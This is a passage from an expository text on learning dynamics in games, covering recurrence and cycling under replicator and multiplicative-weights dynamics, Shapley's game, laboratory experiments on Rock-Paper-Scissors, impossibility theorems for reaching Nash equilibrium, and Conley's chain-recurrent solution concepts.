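In larger zero-sum games, the paths may not close into loops, but they still repeat in a weaker sense. Piliouras and Shamma proved in 2014 that under the replicator dynamic, in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended the result to follow-the-regularized-leader in general, even when the players use different penalties. The proof combines conservation of volume with a bound on how far play can travel.

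Matching Pennies shows where the conservation comes from. If we replace each probability with its log-odds, p = ln(x/(1 − x)) and q = ln(y/(1 − y)), the equations become dp/dt = 2(2y − 1) and dq/dt = −2(2x − 1). Each variable's rate of change depends only on the other variable. A patch of starting points may therefore stretch and shear as it moves, but its area stays the same. Larger games work similarly, because a player's accumulated payoff differences depend only on what the opponents do.

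The bound comes from a conserved quantity. If x* is an interior equilibrium, the sum

Σ x*ₐ ln(x*ₐ/xₐ)

over all players and strategies stays constant. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far current play is from equilibrium. In Matching Pennies it equals −½ ln(16V), so it carries the same information as V. Because it is constant, the log-odds cannot run off to infinity.

A patch of starting points has an image at each of the times 1, 2, 3 and so on, made up of the positions its points have reached. These images all have the same volume and lie in one bounded region, so at least two must overlap. If we run both backwards until the earlier one is the original patch again, they still overlap, so some points in the patch return to it later. Poincaré, who was studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, refined this argument in 1890 to show that almost every point returns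 infinitely many times.

Rankings often assume a single population that plays against itself, and the two-player theorem does not settle that case. The theorem covers almost every starting point, but those where both players use the same mixture have zero volume in the two-player space, so it could exclude all of them. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that a single population in a zero-sum game is recurrent if and only if the game has an interior equilibrium. With three strategies, the paths are closed loops. In the biased Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the population circles the equilibrium (1/16, 5/8, 5/16), and the product r·p¹⁰·s⁵ stays constant, where r, p and s are the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors.

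If a game has no interior equilibrium, any strategy that no equilibrium uses dies out. In the earlier example, where agents 1 and 2 draw with each other and both beat agent 3, agent 3 disappears. The agents that survive under this dynamic are therefore those with positive weight in some equilibrium, although the weights do not describe the population at any particular time.

How often should an evaluator expect every agent to survive? Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, answer this for four agents. If aᵢⱼ is agent i's margin over agent j, and not all the margins are zero, all four survive only if some agents beat one another in a cycle and

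a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃ = 0.

Margins estimated from real matches will almost never satisfy this equation exactly, so at least one of the four agents will usually die out. When the equation and the cycle condition both hold, every interior path is either a fixed point or a stable closed loop.

### Learning in rounds

Computer programs learn in rounds, and with a constant learning rate this turns the loops of Matching Pennies into outward spirals. In log-odds coordinates, each round of multiplicative weights moves play along the tangent to the current loop. The loops are convex in these coordinates, so the step always lands outside. Starting from x = 0.9 and y = 0.5 with η = 0.1, one step moves y to 0.460 and lowers V from 0.0225 to 0.0224. V keeps falling until each player chooses heads or tails almost with certainty, and play then swings between these extremes. Cheung, in *Multiplicative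 Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (2018), proves that play approaches the boundary for any constant learning rate in a class of games that includes two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium.

Small changes to the algorithm reverse the spiral. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, the replicator equations are approximately da/dt = b and db/dt = −a, a pure rotation. An ordinary step of size η multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so play moves outward. An extra-gradient player takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and moves according to the payoffs found at the trial point. If both players do this, the distance is multiplied by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is less than 1 when η is below 1. With η = 0.1, an ordinary step increases the distance by about 0.5%, and an extra-gradient step reduces it by about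 0.5%.

Optimistic multiplicative weights has a similar effect without the trial step. It replaces the latest payoff uᵢ(t) with 2uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(t−1), which is what the next payoff will be if the most recent change repeats. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that this algorithm converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough.

These methods are useful for computing a Nash rating. They are weaker evidence about how populations behave, because imitators copy what has already worked and take no trial steps. They also don't make every equilibrium reachable. In the coordination game, both methods still move away from the even mixture.

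### Do the averages settle?

The standard defence of Nash equilibrium is that the average of play over time converges even though play itself cycles. In Matching Pennies, this follows from the log-odds equation, dp/dt = 2(2y − 1). Integrating it shows that the average of 2y − 1 up to time T is (p(T) − p(0))/(2T). The numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the average of y approaches ½.

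The argument extends to any no-regret learners in a two-player zero-sum game. If each player's average regret is at most ε, their average mixtures form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. An analyst can therefore approximate an equilibrium by running two learners against each other and averaging their mixtures.

The average is less satisfactory as a prediction of behaviour. A player who alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time on average but is completely predictable. Papadimitriou and Piliouras object that someone who treats a game as an experiment should care about what happens in it, and the average may be a mixture that nobody ever plays.

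The result also depends on how the payoffs change. Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* that when the payoffs of a zero-sum game evolve in response to the population, paths remain recurrent and average behaviour converges to the equilibrium of the time-averaged game. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* shows that when payoffs instead vary on a fixed schedule, such as by time of day, paths remain recurrent but average behaviour can fail to converge, even if the equilibrium stays the same.

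The defence can fail altogether outside zero-sum games, because average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which can be very large. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms that converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium in which players use only strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do.

Lloyd Shapley found a more natural failure in 1964. One version of Shapley's game is Rock-Paper-Scissors with a prize of 1 for the winner and nothing for a loss or a draw:

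| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Paper | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each strategy a third of the time, and each has an expected payoff of ⅓. Suppose instead that both players follow fictitious play, and that the row player is winning with Paper against Rock. The column player eventually switches to Scissors, and the row player responds with Rock. The column player then switches to Paper, the row player to Scissors, and the column player to Rock. The row player then returns to Paper, and the cycle of six profiles starts again.

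The losing player switches only when the opponent's new strategy makes up enough of the opponent's past record, which takes more rounds as the record gets longer. With these payoffs, each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a full lap takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The latest runs are always long enough to move the average, so each strategy's share of a player's record keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at a third.

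*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) explains why Matching Pennies differs from Shapley's game. Its cycle has only four profiles, and in continuous time each lap takes exactly as long as the last, so the averages can settle. The paper cites a theorem by Krishna and Sjöström that rules this out for any longer stable cycle in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium. Shapley's result for fictitious play also holds under the replicator dynamic. Play again approaches the six-profile cycle and pauses longer at each corner, and the time average traces the same polygon.

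### A cycle that pays more than the equilibrium

In Shapley's game, cycling players avoid draws, so together they earn 1 per round instead of the ⅔ they would earn at equilibrium. The gap can be far larger in a version of James Jordan's 1993 game, which has three players with two strategies each and the same kind of six-profile cycle. Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues analyse this version, which has unequal payoffs, in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (2011).

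Three players sit in a circle and each chooses heads or tails. A player gets 0 for matching the previous player, 1 for playing heads against tails, and M for playing tails against heads, where M can be made large. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and the players' combined payoff is 3M/(M + 1), which is always below 3.

If the players start at heads, heads, tails, player 2 matches player 1 and so switches to tails. Player 3 now matches player 2 and switches to heads, which makes player 1 match player 3 and switch to tails. The switching continues through all six profiles in which the players are not unanimous. In each, one player earns M, another earns 1 and the third earns 0, for a total of M + 1. When M = 10, the total is 11, compared with about 2.7 at equilibrium. The equilibrium total is low because the players randomize independently, so about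 three quarters of the time they all choose tails and earn nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for M of at least 7, the replicator dynamic approaches this cycle from every interior starting point except those where all three players use the same mixture. The total payoff approaches M + 1, the maximum possible in the game. Ligett and Piliouras (2011) summarize the result by saying that the cycle can be arbitrarily better than the best Nash equilibrium. An evaluator who used the equilibrium to estimate how well these learners do would underestimate their payoff by a factor that grows with M.

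The proof covers one family of games, and cycling can also be harmful. Piliouras and colleagues study large populations choosing among congested routes, where delays grow as the p-th power of traffic. If the learners react too strongly to delays, the average delay can be 2^p times the optimum. With two identical roads, everyone moves to the road that was empty last time, so everyone meets the full traffic instead of half of it. At p = 4, the delay is 16 times what it would be if traffic split evenly.

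### Chaos in small games

Cycles are predictable, but games with more strategies allow more complicated motion. In a game with two players and two strategies each, the state is a point in a square. Paths of the replicator dynamic cannot cross, so in a square they can do little more than approach fixed points or form loops. With three strategies each, describing the state takes four numbers, and paths can wind around one another without crossing.

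In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated two players learning a zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors game in which ties favour one player. They found chaos, meaning that nearly identical starting points lead to completely different play later. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2021) also notes that two players with three strategies each are enough for chaos.

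Chaos and recurrence can occur together, since a path may keep returning to its starting point at unpredictable times. Piliouras and colleagues show that chaos is possible even when players achieve the best known rate for swap regret, a stricter standard than ordinary regret because it also considers whether a player would have gained by replacing every use of one strategy with another. An evaluator may still be able to measure how often each agent is common over a long period, but cannot predict which agent will lead on a given date.

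### People in cyclic games

Economists have also tested whether people cycle. An early clue came from experiments that O'Neill published in 1987. Brown and Rosenthal later found that the players' average choices were close to equilibrium, but successive choices were correlated, which independent randomization would not produce.

*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) uses two games with the same equilibrium but different predictions from learning theory. Each game adds a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to Rock-Paper-Scissors. In the stable game, the payoffs are 60 for a tie, 150 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the unstable game, they are 90 for a tie, 120 for a win and 0 for a loss. Compared with a tie, a loss in the unstable game lowers the payoff by 90 while a win raises it by only 30, and this makes cycles grow. The equilibrium of both games puts weight ½ on Dumb and 1/6 on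 each of the other strategies.

The predictions for the unstable game come from a variant of fictitious play in which recent rounds count for more. With this fading memory, the laps of a Shapley cycle stop lengthening and average play settles at a point, the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. In the unstable game, the TASP gives Dumb no weight. The researchers also paid some groups two and a half times as much as others. Learning theory predicts that higher pay moves play away from equilibrium in the unstable game. Quantal response theory, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, predicts that it moves play closer to equilibrium in both games.

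The experiment had 12 sessions of 12 people each, matched in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. In the unstable game with high pay, people chose the strategy Dumb least often and play was furthest from equilibrium, as learning theory predicts. But the frequency of Dumb was still well above zero. The TASP fitted average play in that treatment only slightly better than Nash equilibrium did, and the researchers reported no evidence of cycles.

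Rounds and random pairing make cycles hard to see, so the same researchers built software that lets people adjust continuously. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight people played against their group's average in periods of 180 seconds. A colour map showed them the current payoff of every possible mixture. There were 11 sessions of 25 periods. All three games had the same equilibrium, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which was stable in one game and unstable in the other two. Play in the two unstable games should cycle in opposite directions.

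Cycles appeared clearly when people's mixtures moved gradually towards their chosen targets. In sample periods, groups completed about ten large counterclockwise cycles in one unstable game and eleven clockwise cycles in the other, as learning theory predicts. Groups in the stable game completed about a dozen smaller, irregular cycles, which persisted even though the theory predicts that they should die out. Average play was closer to Nash equilibrium than to equal thirds, and closer still to the TASP where the two differ. The last comparison is delicate because each probability in the first unstable game's TASP, (0.24, 0.31, 0.45), is within 0.06 of its equilibrium value.

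Evidence from games played in rounds is less clear. Hoffman and colleagues ran 30 sessions of eight people for 100 rounds each, with a payoff of −1 for a loss and 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win. Average play was close to equal thirds, and its distance from equilibrium exceeded sampling noise only when the payoff for a win was 0.1. Hoffman and colleagues reported no cycles. Cason and colleagues also found weak cycles or none in the treatments they ran in rounds. However, *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in Cason and colleagues' method of counting cycles and finds significant cycles in those treatments as well. Part of the apparent difference between continuous play and play in rounds may therefore come from how the researchers counted cycles.

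## Whether any learning rule can reach Nash equilibrium in every game

Each learning rule described so far fails to reach equilibrium in some game, but a better rule might succeed in every game. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that researchers have often tried, with limited success, to show that learning dynamics converge to Nash equilibrium. The question matters because people often defend Nash equilibrium as a prediction by arguing that players will eventually reach it.

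Players with unlimited knowledge and computing power could work out an equilibrium and move towards it. Whether more realistic players can reach one depends on what they know about one another, whether they can remember or experiment, and how much they can calculate before each move.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

It is usually easier to observe what other players do than to find out what they want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. In symbols,

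dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x is the current mixed profile and uᵢ is player i's payoff function. The replicator dynamic is uncoupled, and so is fictitious play.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled dynamic converges in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Convergence here means that play approaches the equilibrium from every starting point and that small deviations die out exponentially. The proof doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so the obstacle is the players' lack of information rather than any particular kind of behaviour.

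One of their proofs uses a version of Jordan's three-player game, from the previous section, in which each player wants to differ from the next one around the circle. Player i earns 1 for playing tails when the next player plays heads, aᵢ for playing heads when the next player plays tails, and 0 for a match. In equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between heads and tails, so the player after i chooses heads with probability aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ). If every aᵢ is 1, all three players choose heads half the time.

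If a₃ rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of heads rises to 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, because player 1 comes after player 3. The other two players stay at ½. A convergent dynamic must be at rest at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled player 1 behaves as in the original game. Player 1 must therefore also stay at 0.52 in the original game when the others are at ½. The same argument works for any probability close to ½ and for players 2 and 3, so no player corrects a small deviation of its own when the others are at ½.

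Close to an equilibrium, a smooth dynamic is approximately linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes how each player's deviation affects how fast each player's strategy changes. Here the diagonal entries, which give each player's effect on itself, are all 0. The eigenvalues, which determine how fast deviations grow or shrink, add up to the sum of the diagonal, so their sum is also 0. At a stable equilibrium, they would all have negative real parts and therefore a negative sum. Therefore, no uncoupled dynamic can converge both in the original game and in all the games close to it.

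This result does not apply to some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's. Uncoupled players can also reach the set of correlated equilibria in any game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law under which coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic.

### Adding memory

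In the proof, a player's current mixture is the only thing that carries over from one moment to the next. Players who also keep track of past payoffs have more options. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, describe players who keep a smoothed record z of their payoffs p and respond to

p + c(p − z),

where c is a positive constant. This is a forecast, because p − z shows which way payoffs have been moving. Optimistic multiplicative weights, from the previous section, uses the same idea in discrete rounds. Earlier research found that players who anticipate in this way can reach the equilibrium of a game that defeats memoryless uncoupled players.

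Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that if an interior equilibrium is isolated and meets a regularity condition that holds in almost all games, some uncoupled rule with extra memory converges to it from nearby starting points. However, no single rule works for all games.

The proof uses pairs of four-player games with the same payoff tables. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player around a circle, while in the other, the players form two separate pairs. Changing who faces whom swaps an odd number of columns in the Jacobian, which reverses the sign of its determinant. The two determinants would have the same sign if the equilibrium were stable in both games, so any rule that makes it stable in one game makes it unstable in the other.

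Even when a rule with memory succeeds, it may be a poor model of learning. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) study gradient play, in which players shift their mixtures toward higher payoffs. With added memory, this rule can converge to the coin-toss equilibrium of the coordination game, but only if the memory is unstable, meaning its contents can grow without limit even after payoffs have settled. They call such dynamics "unsuitable, if not irrational, as a model of learning."

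### Adding chance

Random search can get much closer to a universal rule. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, imagine a player with a shelf of hats, each full of tickets with actions written on them. A hat represents a mixed strategy, and the player follows four steps:

1. In every period of a long day, draw a ticket from the current hat, take that action and put the ticket back.
2. Now and then, when the telephone rings, choose an action uniformly at random instead.
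3. At the end of the day, compare the average payoff from each action taken during calls with the average payoff from the hat.
4. If some action did better than the hat by more than a set tolerance, pick a new hat at random, with every hat having some chance. Otherwise, keep the old one.

In Foster and Young's learning rule, each player uses only its own payoffs and need not know that it has an opponent. They prove that, with suitable settings, two players using the rule in any finite two-player game are eventually within ε of equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at any given time. Dissatisfied players search widely and satisfied players stay put, so play reaches a near-equilibrium much faster than it leaves one. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that the players' mixtures converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart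 and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that a simpler rule is enough if a game has a pure equilibrium, because players can reach one by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods.

Such searches can be extremely slow. Hart and Mansour prove in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that if players initially know only their own payoffs, the number of bits they must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Foster and Young warn against reading regret testing literally as a model of how people behave. Their theorem shows that simple players can find an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that real populations do.

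### A game whose equilibria form a loop

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allow players to know everything about the game, including one another's payoffs. Their theorem covers any continuous, deterministic rule that determines later mixed profiles from the current one, in continuous time or in rounds. The only required link between the rule and the game is Nash stationarity, meaning that play at a Nash equilibrium stays there.

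Their definition of convergence uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each profile a height such that play always moves downhill. They call a dynamic Nash convergent if some continuous function V, with values between 0 and 1, meets two conditions:

- From any profile that is not a Nash equilibrium, V falls strictly as play proceeds.
- V has the same value at any two equilibria in the same connected set.

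In most games, equilibria are isolated points and the second condition has no effect. It matters in a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Y | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Z | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

X is a best response whatever the opponent does. Y is equally good only if the opponent never plays X, and Z is equally good only if the opponent never plays Z. Six of the nine cells are therefore pure equilibria: XX, XZ, YY, YZ, ZX and ZY, with the row player's choice first.

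Each of these equilibria differs from the next by one player's choice, and ZX differs from XX in the same way. At each step, the player who switches is indifferent between the two strategies, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. Together, the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides, and the game has no other equilibria. The loop lies in a four-dimensional space because two numbers describe each player's mixture.

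Milionis and colleagues prove that no dynamic is Nash convergent in this game. Their proof uses the Conley index, a tool from topology that records the holes in the region around an attractor, but the main idea can be explained with a disc:

1. Suppose a suitable V exists. Its lowest value must be on the loop, because V would fall further from anywhere else. V is constant on the loop, so the whole loop has this lowest value.
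2. Play therefore runs downhill towards the loop from every starting point. After some long enough time T, every path is inside a thin tube around the loop.
3. Before play begins, stretch a disc across the loop, like a soap film on a wire ring. This is possible because the space of mixed profiles has no holes.
4. Let the dynamic carry every point of the disc for time T. The edge stays where it is, because it consists of equilibria, and the rest of the disc moves into the tube. The dynamic is continuous, so the disc doesn't tear.
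5. The tube now contains a disc whose edge runs once around it. But the tube has a hole through the middle, like a doughnut, and no disc inside it can have such an edge. So V cannot exist.

A dynamic can fail in this game in two ways. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, shows that if the loop attracts every path that starts close to it, some paths that start elsewhere never reach it.

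Alternatively, every path may end at an equilibrium, but some paths that start close to the loop first move far away from it. For example, every point on a round disc could move straight up, slow down near the rim and stop there. Every path then ends on the rim, but a small nudge off the bottom of the rim sends play to the top, and more small nudges along the rim can bring it back to the bottom. No V describes this motion, because V would need the same value at the top and bottom of the rim and yet have to fall on the way up. The same motion on a disc stretched across the Kohlberg–Mertens loop gives a dynamic in which every player eventually arrives at an equilibrium, but small disturbances can keep play going in circles. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some players must fail to arrive under every dynamic.

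### Ties and approximate equilibria

The exact result depends on ties between payoffs. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy that uses k pure strategies has more than k pure best responses. The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate because all three strategies are best responses to Y. Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks such ties and leaves a finite number of equilibria. An evaluator who estimates payoffs from noisy matches will rarely see exact ties, although copies of the same agent can create them.

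Milionis and colleagues show that every non-degenerate game has a convergent dynamic. The dynamic moves in a straight line towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total amount that players could gain by switching to best responses. The speed is 0 at every equilibrium, so the dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity. The distance to the chosen equilibrium serves as V.

The impossibility returns if the goal is an approximate equilibrium. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the set of ε-equilibria is a thickened version of the loop, and for small ε it still has a hole. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the hole remains at least up to ε = 0.09 and closes before ε reaches 0.12, according to the 2022 calculations.

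Small changes to the payoffs don't remove this hole. Suppose the squares of the changes to the game's 18 payoffs sum to at most 0.02². The altered game's 0.04-equilibria then include the whole original loop and lie within the original game's 0.08-equilibria, so they still surround a hole. The same argument therefore rules out convergence for a set of games with positive measure, meaning that randomly chosen payoffs have a nonzero chance of producing such a game.

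This version, however, makes the stronger assumption that every ε-equilibrium is a resting point, so a player who could still gain slightly less than ε must stay put. Real learners have no obvious reason to do so. The altered games still have dynamics that converge to their exact equilibria, because without this assumption players can keep responding to small gains.

Neither version of the impossibility result applies to random rules. Players who repeatedly jump to a random profile will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long. It is less clear whether the result covers rules with memory. Milionis and colleagues suggest treating memory as part of the state, which recovers the impossibility under further assumptions, but they leave open how far the result extends to optimistic learning.

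### Convergent dynamics that are too hard to compute

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is computation. They separate three requirements that a dynamic might meet:

| Requirement | Can a dynamic meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every path ends at a Nash equilibrium | Yes, in every game |
| A Lyapunov function also falls along every path outside equilibrium | Yes, in every game |
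| The function also has equal values across each connected set of equilibria, and no equilibrium moves | Not in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, but yes in every non-degenerate game |

A rule that moves players straight towards a chosen equilibrium meets the first two requirements everywhere, but it hardly counts as learning because players would have to know the equilibrium before they began. Biggar and colleagues therefore add a condition called local tractability, which requires that players can compute the next step from any mixed profile in time polynomial in the size of the game, though the number of steps may still be exponential.

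If players could compute the straight-line dynamic this easily, a single step would show the direction of an equilibrium. In the coordination game, for example, if y increases twice as fast as x from x = 0.8 and y = 0.6, extending the line leads to x = y = 1, where both players choose A. Biggar and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. In a two-player game, the position along the line is the only unknown, and the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in it, which a computer can solve by sorting their roots.

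One step of the dynamic would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium of any game quickly. That would imply that PPAD equals P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

Biggar and colleagues also construct a convergent dynamic that uses all the equilibria of a non-degenerate game. It divides the strategy space into slabs with parallel walls. Play on a wall moves towards an equilibrium on that wall, and play inside a slab moves towards an equilibrium inside it, bending near the walls to keep the motion continuous. If the game has only one equilibrium, play always heads straight for it. If there are several, the direction of motion at a randomly chosen point almost never points straight at any of them. Checking the direction at one random point would therefore almost certainly show whether the equilibrium is unique, which is NP-hard to decide.

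If players could compute the steps of this dynamic quickly, NP would equal RP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve if it may sometimes answer no when the correct answer is yes, but never makes the opposite mistake. Few researchers expect the two classes to be equal.

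A third result covers any dynamic with a Lyapunov function, provided that both the steps and the function are easy to compute. If such a dynamic reached Nash equilibrium in every game, finding an equilibrium would amount to improving a score step by step until no step improves it. Problems of that kind form the class PLS, and those in both PLS and PPAD form the class CLS. All of PPAD would then lie inside PLS, so PPAD would equal CLS, which most researchers doubt. Finding equilibria could still be slow, since the number of improvements could be exponential.

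The paper's Impossibility Conjecture is that P = PPAD if every game has a locally tractable dynamic that converges to Nash equilibrium, even one without a Lyapunov function. Dropping the Lyapunov function makes the result harder to prove because each step of the dynamic might be easy to compute even though the whole path is far too long to follow.

### Why the conjecture may be hard to prove

All three partial results treat the dynamic as a black box, using only the steps it returns. Biggar and colleagues give evidence that this approach won't settle the conjecture. They imagine a contest in which Alice claims to have a convergent dynamic for a game and Bob asks for its next step at a limited number of profiles. Bob wins if he can use her answers to find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

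Alice answers with tiny steps of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which shifts probability toward strategies that earn more than the average. Bob could have computed these steps himself, so he learns nothing from them. This dynamic does not always converge, but Alice only has to show that some convergent dynamic agrees with her answers. She uses one that takes those tiny steps at the profiles Bob asked about and moves straight to an equilibrium almost everywhere else, with a smooth transition in between.

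Biggar and colleagues prove that Alice can always win the contest if P and PPAD differ. A proof of the conjecture will therefore probably need more information about a dynamic than its values at a limited number of points.

### Prediction and advice

These results weaken the claim that players will reach equilibrium in every game, but they are little evidence about any one game. Optimistic multiplicative weights converges in many zero-sum games, and several simple rules converge in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching strategies. An evaluator who uses Nash equilibrium to predict which agents will persist therefore needs evidence about the particular game and learning process. The general case against such predictions is also incomplete. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is unconditional, but players can avoid its result by using memory or randomness.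 The 2023 theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence, and the Impossibility Conjecture remains unproved.

Playing a Nash equilibrium strategy remains sound advice in two-player zero-sum games, because the strategy's safety does not depend on what the opponent learns. Hart and Mas-Colell distinguish being in equilibrium from converging to it. Aumann and Brandenburger showed in 1995 that if players know one another's strategies and their own payoffs, and each plays a best response, they are in equilibrium. Uncoupled players have the same information, but it does not guarantee that they will reach equilibrium if they start outside it.

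The advice is less reliable when its value depends on other players following it too, as in the coordination game. In a larger game, an adviser cannot assume that the other players will learn their part of the recommended equilibrium, or of any equilibrium.

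## Solution concepts built on recurrence

Theorists who want a solution concept that matches how players learn can look for better learning rules or replace Nash equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras replace it, defining a game's outcomes as the states that play keeps returning to, even after a small disturbance. In the coordination game, only the two equilibria where the players match fit this definition, while in Matching Pennies every state does.

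Larger games need a more careful definition, since their paths can be chaotic and may never repeat exactly. Mathematicians spent decades looking for a looser definition of a cycle under which every path would end in one. Charles Conley found it in the 1970s, too late for Nash, who had built his concept on the topology available in 1950.

### Returning with the help of rounding errors

Suppose Alice simulates a game's dynamic on a computer that rounds every result. Bob controls the rounding and can replace each computed state with any state less than ε away. If he can return the simulation to exactly where it started, Alice will think the starting state is on a cycle. A state is chain recurrent if Bob can do this from that state for every ε > 0, although he may need more steps when ε is smaller.

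To make this exact, write φᵗ(x) for the state that play reaches from x after time t. An (ε, T)-chain from x to y is a finite list of states x = x₀, x₁, …, xₙ = y and times t₀, …, tₙ₋₁, each at least T, such that for every i below n

distance(φ^(tᵢ)(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) < ε.

Each step of a chain follows the dynamic for at least time T and then shifts the state by less than ε. Without the minimum time, small shifts alone could connect any two states, whatever the dynamic. A state is chain recurrent if, for every positive ε and T, a chain leads from it back to itself. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same chain component if, for every positive ε and T, chains lead from each to the other.

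In Matching Pennies, Bob can move play from x = 0.9, y = 0.5 to the equilibrium at x = y = ½, which the replicator dynamic alone never reaches. He waits until play returns to its starting point, nudges it inward by just under 0.01, lets it follow the new, smaller loop, and repeats. The distance is 0.4, so 41 nudges are enough. If each nudge must be smaller than 0.001, he needs 401. He can move play back out in the same way.

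A chain recurrent state need not lie on a true cycle. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, give the example of two points moving around equal circles at speeds whose ratio is √2. The pair never returns exactly to its starting position, but it comes arbitrarily close, so an arbitrarily small nudge is enough to return it there.

### Conley's theorem

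Conley proved that every continuous dynamic on a closed, bounded space has a complete Lyapunov function. This is a continuous function γ with three properties:

- Outside the chain recurrent states, γ falls strictly along every path.
- Two chain recurrent states have the same value of γ exactly when they belong to the same chain component.
- The values of γ on the chain components do not fill any interval.

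Every path therefore descends towards a chain component. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that every game behaves like a potential game if chain components replace equilibria as the solution concept.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for the Kohlberg–Mertens game. That theorem is about functions that fall everywhere outside the Nash equilibria, whereas γ may stay constant on a larger set. In the disc example from the previous section, small nudges can keep play going in circles, so the whole disc is one chain component and γ is constant on it.

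Conley's theorem covers every game because it sets no limit on the size of a chain component. If a component fills the whole space, the theorem still holds but rules out no outcomes. It also doesn't describe how long play takes to approach a component or how play moves inside one.

### One component or five

In Matching Pennies, the component fills the whole space. Play there is Poincaré recurrent, so almost every state is chain recurrent. The set of chain recurrent states is closed (it contains every state it comes arbitrarily close to), so it is the entire square. Conley also showed that the chain components are the connected pieces of this set, and since the square is connected, there is only one. Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove the same result for every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium.

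The equilibrium of Matching Pennies therefore has no special status among the outcomes. An evaluator gets no ranking, but can tell from the size of the component that small errors make play unpredictable.

In the coordination game, both players receive the same expected payoff, u = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), where x and y are their probabilities of choosing A. Under the replicator dynamic,

du/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² + y(1 − y)(2x − 1)².

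Neither term is ever negative, and both are zero only at the four pure profiles and the even mixture. These five fixed points are the chain components. From any other state, play moves to a higher payoff, and to return it to that state Bob would have to lower the payoff through levels that contain no fixed point. He can't, because at those levels the payoff rises more during each stretch of time T than a sufficiently small nudge can lower it.

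The five components differ in stability. A small nudge away from either mismatch, where the payoff is 0, can send play to the even mixture or to a match. A small nudge away from the even mixture, where the payoff is ½, can send play to either match. No small nudge dislodges play from a match, where the payoff is 1. A sink chain component is one that play cannot leave through arbitrarily small nudges. The coordination game has two, the matches, so this solution concept excludes the even mixture, which is the coin-toss equilibrium.

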